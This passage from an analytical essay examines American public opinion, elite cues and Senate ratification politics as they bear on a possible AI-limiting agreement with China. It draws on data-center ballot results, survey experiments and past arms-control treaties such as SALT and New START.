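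Voters don't always vote according to their opinions, even strong ones. Most Republicans opposed having a data center in their area, and most of them still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Survey researchers argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the issue did help Democrats. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 percent, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But they interviewed each person only once, so they can't rule out that some voters turned against data centers because Trump supported them.

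When voters decided directly on data center development, the side opposing it won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or objected to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the 27 approved measures were in Ohio, and the restrictions ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval.

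The ballot results are good evidence that Americans will vote to restrain AI companies, but weak evidence that they would vote for a joint limit with China, because people who vote against a nearby data center give up little and concede nothing to a foreign government. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, thought voters were angry less about any particular thing AI did than about a world moving out of their control. A president could present an agreement with China as a way to regain control, while an opponent could say it hands control to Beijing.

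Because few voters choose candidates based on AI, people who care a great deal about it also have more influence. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. A senator who expects 1 percent of her voters to choose based on AI has more reason to fear a well-funded campaign against her than to fear those voters. Voters rejected industry-backed candidates in several races in November, but in those races the opposing side had a local grievance, which an AI treaty would not create.

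Salience can also rise quickly. The polls measured how much people cared about AI before any agreement existed. If the press reported that China had cheated on one, many more than 1 percent might care.

### When leaders take sides

Foreign policy is far from most people's daily lives, so voters often rely on elite cues. Guisinger and Saunders designed their nine questions to find out whose cues influence opinion. A quarter of respondents read only the description of the policy. The rest also read that many experts favored a certain position, with the experts described as Democratic, as Republican or without a party label.

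One question was how Washington should respond to accusations that China manipulated its currency. The experts favored keeping the government's policy of not retaliating, but at the start only 13 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans agreed. The published estimates imply that agreement among Democrats rose to about 36 percent after they heard from experts whose party was not identified. Among Republicans who took a side, opponents outnumbered supporters by about eight to one when they heard no expert view. That ratio fell to about 1.5 to one when the experts were Republicans and 1.7 to one when they were Democrats. Expert endorsement therefore increased support for a conciliatory policy toward China even when the experts belonged to the other party.

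On shifting the military's focus to China, Democratic experts persuaded Democrats, while neutral and Republican experts had no clear effect on them. Democratic experts seemed, if anything, to push Republicans the other way. On an airstrike against Iran's nuclear program and on "cap and trade" (tradable limits on greenhouse gases), the parties already disagreed sharply, and people listened mainly to their own side.

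Guisinger and Saunders conclude that whose message works depends on how many people don't yet share the experts' view and how far apart the parties are. An AI agreement with China probably falls in the middle on both. In May, about six in ten Democrats and four in ten Republicans told Fox News they wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries. That 20-point gap is close to the partisan gap on shifting the military toward China. If the pattern holds, Republicans would need to hear the case from Republicans or from experts they see as neutral, and a campaign run by Democrats could backfire.

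The middle position may not last. Cap and trade began as a Republican idea with wide support and later became a mainly Democratic one. The Annenberg survey suggests that AI has not yet made the same shift. Respondents judged whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, and more of them answered "about the same" on AI regulation, 24 percent, than on any other issue. But 73 percent of Democrats and only 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but only because the parties were even further apart on the other issues, so it is weak evidence of consensus on AI.

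Other studies disagree about how much leaders can change public opinion. Alley (2023) grouped each party's supporters by how isolationist and how militant they were, and found that cues from their own party's leaders changed views on military alliances in most of the groups, though some people's views remained rigid. Five experiments summarized in PoliSciData's *Elite vs Peer Influence in Foreign Policy Opinions* found that peers influence people's views on international affairs at least as much as political elites do. A president's endorsement of a deal might therefore matter less than what people's friends think of it.

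### Did Republicans follow Trump in September?

In September 2026 Trump argued against slowing AI, saying this would give China an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll late that month, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Six months earlier, 53 percent of Republicans in the Annenberg survey thought there was too little regulation of AI.

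The two figures are similar but come from different questions, so they can't show whether Republicans changed their minds. A fall in Republican concern of five or even ten points could have gone undetected because the wording changed. The figures rule out only a collapse, since around half of Republicans were still uneasy about AI after their president had told them that slowing down would help China. Measuring a shift would require Republicans' answers to the same question in both August and October, and nobody appears to have published these.

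Republicans have more clearly departed from Trump on data centers. Trump supported building them and suggested that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should turn them down. In the August survey, 52 percent of Republicans opposed one in their community anyway, and many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction. But Trump's opinion would probably count for more on an agreement in Beijing, which people can't judge for themselves as they can a building near their home. This is consistent with the 77 percent of Republicans who backed his negotiating AI rules with China in May.

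Anyone arguing for a deal would also face a public that is pessimistic about AI's effect on US-China relations. Only 5 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected that effect to be positive, the lowest share for any of the seven areas in the survey.

### Does a Chinese threat bring the parties together?

Some politicians hope that rivalry with China will unite Americans, which would help any policy that needs votes from both parties. Yeung and Xu tested this in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*. They surveyed 4,006 adults online and analyzed the 3,334 who identified with or leaned toward a party. Three randomly chosen groups read a warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, with three examples of Chinese conduct. The researchers attributed the warning to the Biden administration in one group, the Trump administration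 in another and non-partisan experts in the third. A fourth group read nothing.

All respondents then rated four policies on a five-point scale: higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and subsidies for strategic industries. Among respondents who received no warning, Democrats rated the first three 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than Republicans did, and the parties already agreed on subsidies.

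Across three sources and four policies, the warnings narrowed these gaps by a statistically significant amount in only two of twelve comparisons. Biden's warning cut the gap on scientific exchange from 0.49 to 0.20, and the experts' warning cut the gap on trade from 0.40 to 0.14. The second result was no longer significant once Yeung and Xu controlled for traits such as age and ideology. Trump's warning narrowed none of the gaps significantly. It increased Republicans' support for military spending, subsidies and cutting trade, and Democrats moved less on all three.

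All four policies are ways of competing with China or cutting ties with it, so even if the warning had worked perfectly, it would have united the parties behind confrontation. The experiment gives supporters of a joint safety agreement reason not to expect fear of China to win votes from both parties. It is also weak evidence that such fear could make an agreement harder to pass.

### Why a hawk has it easier

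Presidents have sold agreements with rivals before. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, studied how American presidents got arms control treaties through the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Their starting point is the old saying that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have gone to China, and they explain it with a model. A politician's satisfaction with a given level of military effort is

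U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military and f is the share that its rival spends. The first part is the share left for everything else. The second is the American share of international influence, and g is how much the politician values that influence. The value of g is high for hawks and low for doves.

Take an invented case in which both countries spend 20 percent and a treaty would cut both to 10 percent. With g at 0.8 for the hawk and 0.45 for the dove, the formula gives:

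| | No treaty | Both sides cut | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

A hawkish president and a dovish one both like a treaty that both sides keep. If the rival cheats, the hawk is worse off than with no treaty, so she signs only when she trusts the rival to comply. The dove is still slightly better off than with no treaty, because she wanted to spend less anyway. Senators know less than the president about the rival's intentions. They can take a hawk's signature as a sign that the treaty is safe, but they learn little from a dove's.

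The same reasoning applies to AI if m stands for effort spent on AI instead of weapons. A president who wanted to slow AI for the sake of jobs or electricity bills would be the dove. After an election in which many Democrats campaigned against data centers, a future Democratic president who signed a limit with China would be suspected of wanting it even if China ignored it. Trump, who says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, would be more believable. Like Nixon in 1972, he would also be a Republican president facing a Democratic Congress. The likeness is only partial, because the parties are more hostile to each other now, and Kreps and colleagues also allow for opponents who vote against a treaty simply to deny the president a victory.

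### What presidents paid for arms control

Dovish presidents can still get treaties ratified, but Kreps and colleagues argue that they have to make more concessions. They need an endorsement from a respected hawk in the Senate, who can ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover.

Nixon's first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements with the Soviet Union, SALT I, included a treaty on missile defenses that the Senate approved 88 to 2. He promised the military new submarines and bombers, which he had wanted to build anyway. Jimmy Carter signed the follow-up, SALT II, in June 1979 but had a harder time winning Senate approval. Senator Sam Nunn, a fellow Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defense, wanted military spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 percent and resisted a larger increase through the autumn,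 but on 12 December he announced about 4 percent. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

Cross-party backing helped Barack Obama's New START treaty with Russia pass the Senate, but he had to make concessions to get it. The treaty resembled one that the Senate had approved under George W. Bush without a single vote against. Obama still promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear arsenal, more than he wanted to spend. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, withdrew his support anyway, and the administration turned to Bob Corker and to well-known Republicans from earlier administrations, including former secretaries of state. The treaty passed by 71 to 26 in December 2010, a month after the midterms, with the votes of about a third of Republican senators.

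Voters played little part in the Senate's decision on New START. Just before the vote, a Pew survey found a majority in favor of the treaty, but 52 percent of Americans had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing at all. Support from people who have heard so little about a treaty may make it easier for an undecided senator to vote yes, but it can't force a reluctant one to.

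The nuclear freeze had much more active public support. In the early 1980s, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, kept building, and won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported it. Three years later Reagan signed a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 to 5. The movement may have helped push him toward talks, but the agreement came only when Reagan, a hawk, wanted one.

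Public support has not kept agreements in force either. New START expired in 2026 even though 91 percent of Americans wanted to keep a cap on the American and Russian arsenals. Some agreements do survive a change of government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed under a Democratic president and approved by the Senate under Nixon, and START II was signed under a Republican and approved under Bill Clinton. At least four-fifths of each party's senators supported each treaty, and such bipartisan support is probably a better predictor of a treaty's future than any poll.

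### Where the comparison fails

AI lacks some of the conditions that made these bargains possible. Satellites could count missile silos, but a forbidden training run would take place inside a building that looks like other data centers. A trusted senator would therefore find it harder to assure colleagues that the rival was complying, which is the kind of endorsement Carter and Obama bargained for. Congress has also had decades to develop nuclear weapons specialists like Nunn, but only a few years to develop AI specialists.

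The other group presidents had to satisfy was the military chiefs, and a president can appoint chiefs who share his views. He doesn't choose the heads of AI companies, who own the technology that a deal would restrict and have money to spend on political opposition to it.

Concessions to win over hawks would also be harder to arrange for an AI limit than for past arms treaties. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected when Carter and Obama raised spending on weapons that their treaties left out. A hawkish senator asked to endorse an AI limit would probably want tighter chip controls or more military AI in return. Beijing might not accept that, since it would look like the containment that most Chinese respondents already think Washington intends. Americans, by contrast, might well like an AI limit paired with these concessions, because about half wanted more military AI in 2018 and 58 percent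 would sell China no AI chips.

The public may also pay more attention to an AI treaty than it did to New START. Seventy-eight percent of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, whereas 83 percent had heard little or nothing about New START. A debate over an AI limit would draw in people who already dislike the technology, which could help the treaty's supporters, but it would also give opponents a bigger audience for warnings about China.

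A president might avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote. Kreps and colleagues expect polarization to push Democratic presidents toward these agreements, and a Republican could use them too. An executive agreement would be easier to sign than a treaty but also easier for the next president to drop, so China would have reason to ask for something more durable before it gave anything up.

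### What each kind of poll is evidence for

The history of arms control suggests that public opinion loosely limits what a president can sign, and that the Senate decides the rest. Polls can help find those limits, but some kinds of question are much better for this than others.

| Kind of question | Example | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Support after hearing the opposing case | Treaty on autonomous weapons, 74% in favor | A ceiling on the backlash |
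| Trade-off at home | Safety rules or faster AI, 80% to 9% | A ceiling on the backlash to slower AI, if China isn't the issue |
| A specific concession | AI chips for China, 58% would sell none | A warning about that concession |
| Trust in the other side | 74% doubt Beijing would comply with AI limits | A warning about deals without inspections |
| Support for a named leader's talks | Trump negotiating AI rules, 77% of Republicans | Who could sell a deal |
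| One goal rated for importance | American leadership in AI, 77% | Nothing about a deal |
| Cooperation bundled with safety | Working with China on AI risks, 85% | Almost nothing about a deal |

A poll can suggest a ceiling on opposition to a policy by showing respondents the best case against it. If 74 percent still want the policy, no more than 26 percent are against it or undecided, and a campaign that repeats the same arguments should struggle to raise opposition much beyond that. Opposition can rise above the ceiling if party leaders join the campaign, because the survey didn't attribute the arguments to any politician. The ceiling also applies only to the policy in the question, so a result on autonomous weapons doesn't set a ceiling for a verified limit on AI.

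Polls are a more reliable guide to which concessions the public would oppose than to whether it would support a deal. People who reject chip sales can picture the transaction they are rejecting. Opponents of a deal also need only one unpopular clause to campaign against, while supporters have to defend the whole text. A negotiator would therefore learn more from a poll that tested each clause separately than from one that asked about cooperation in general.
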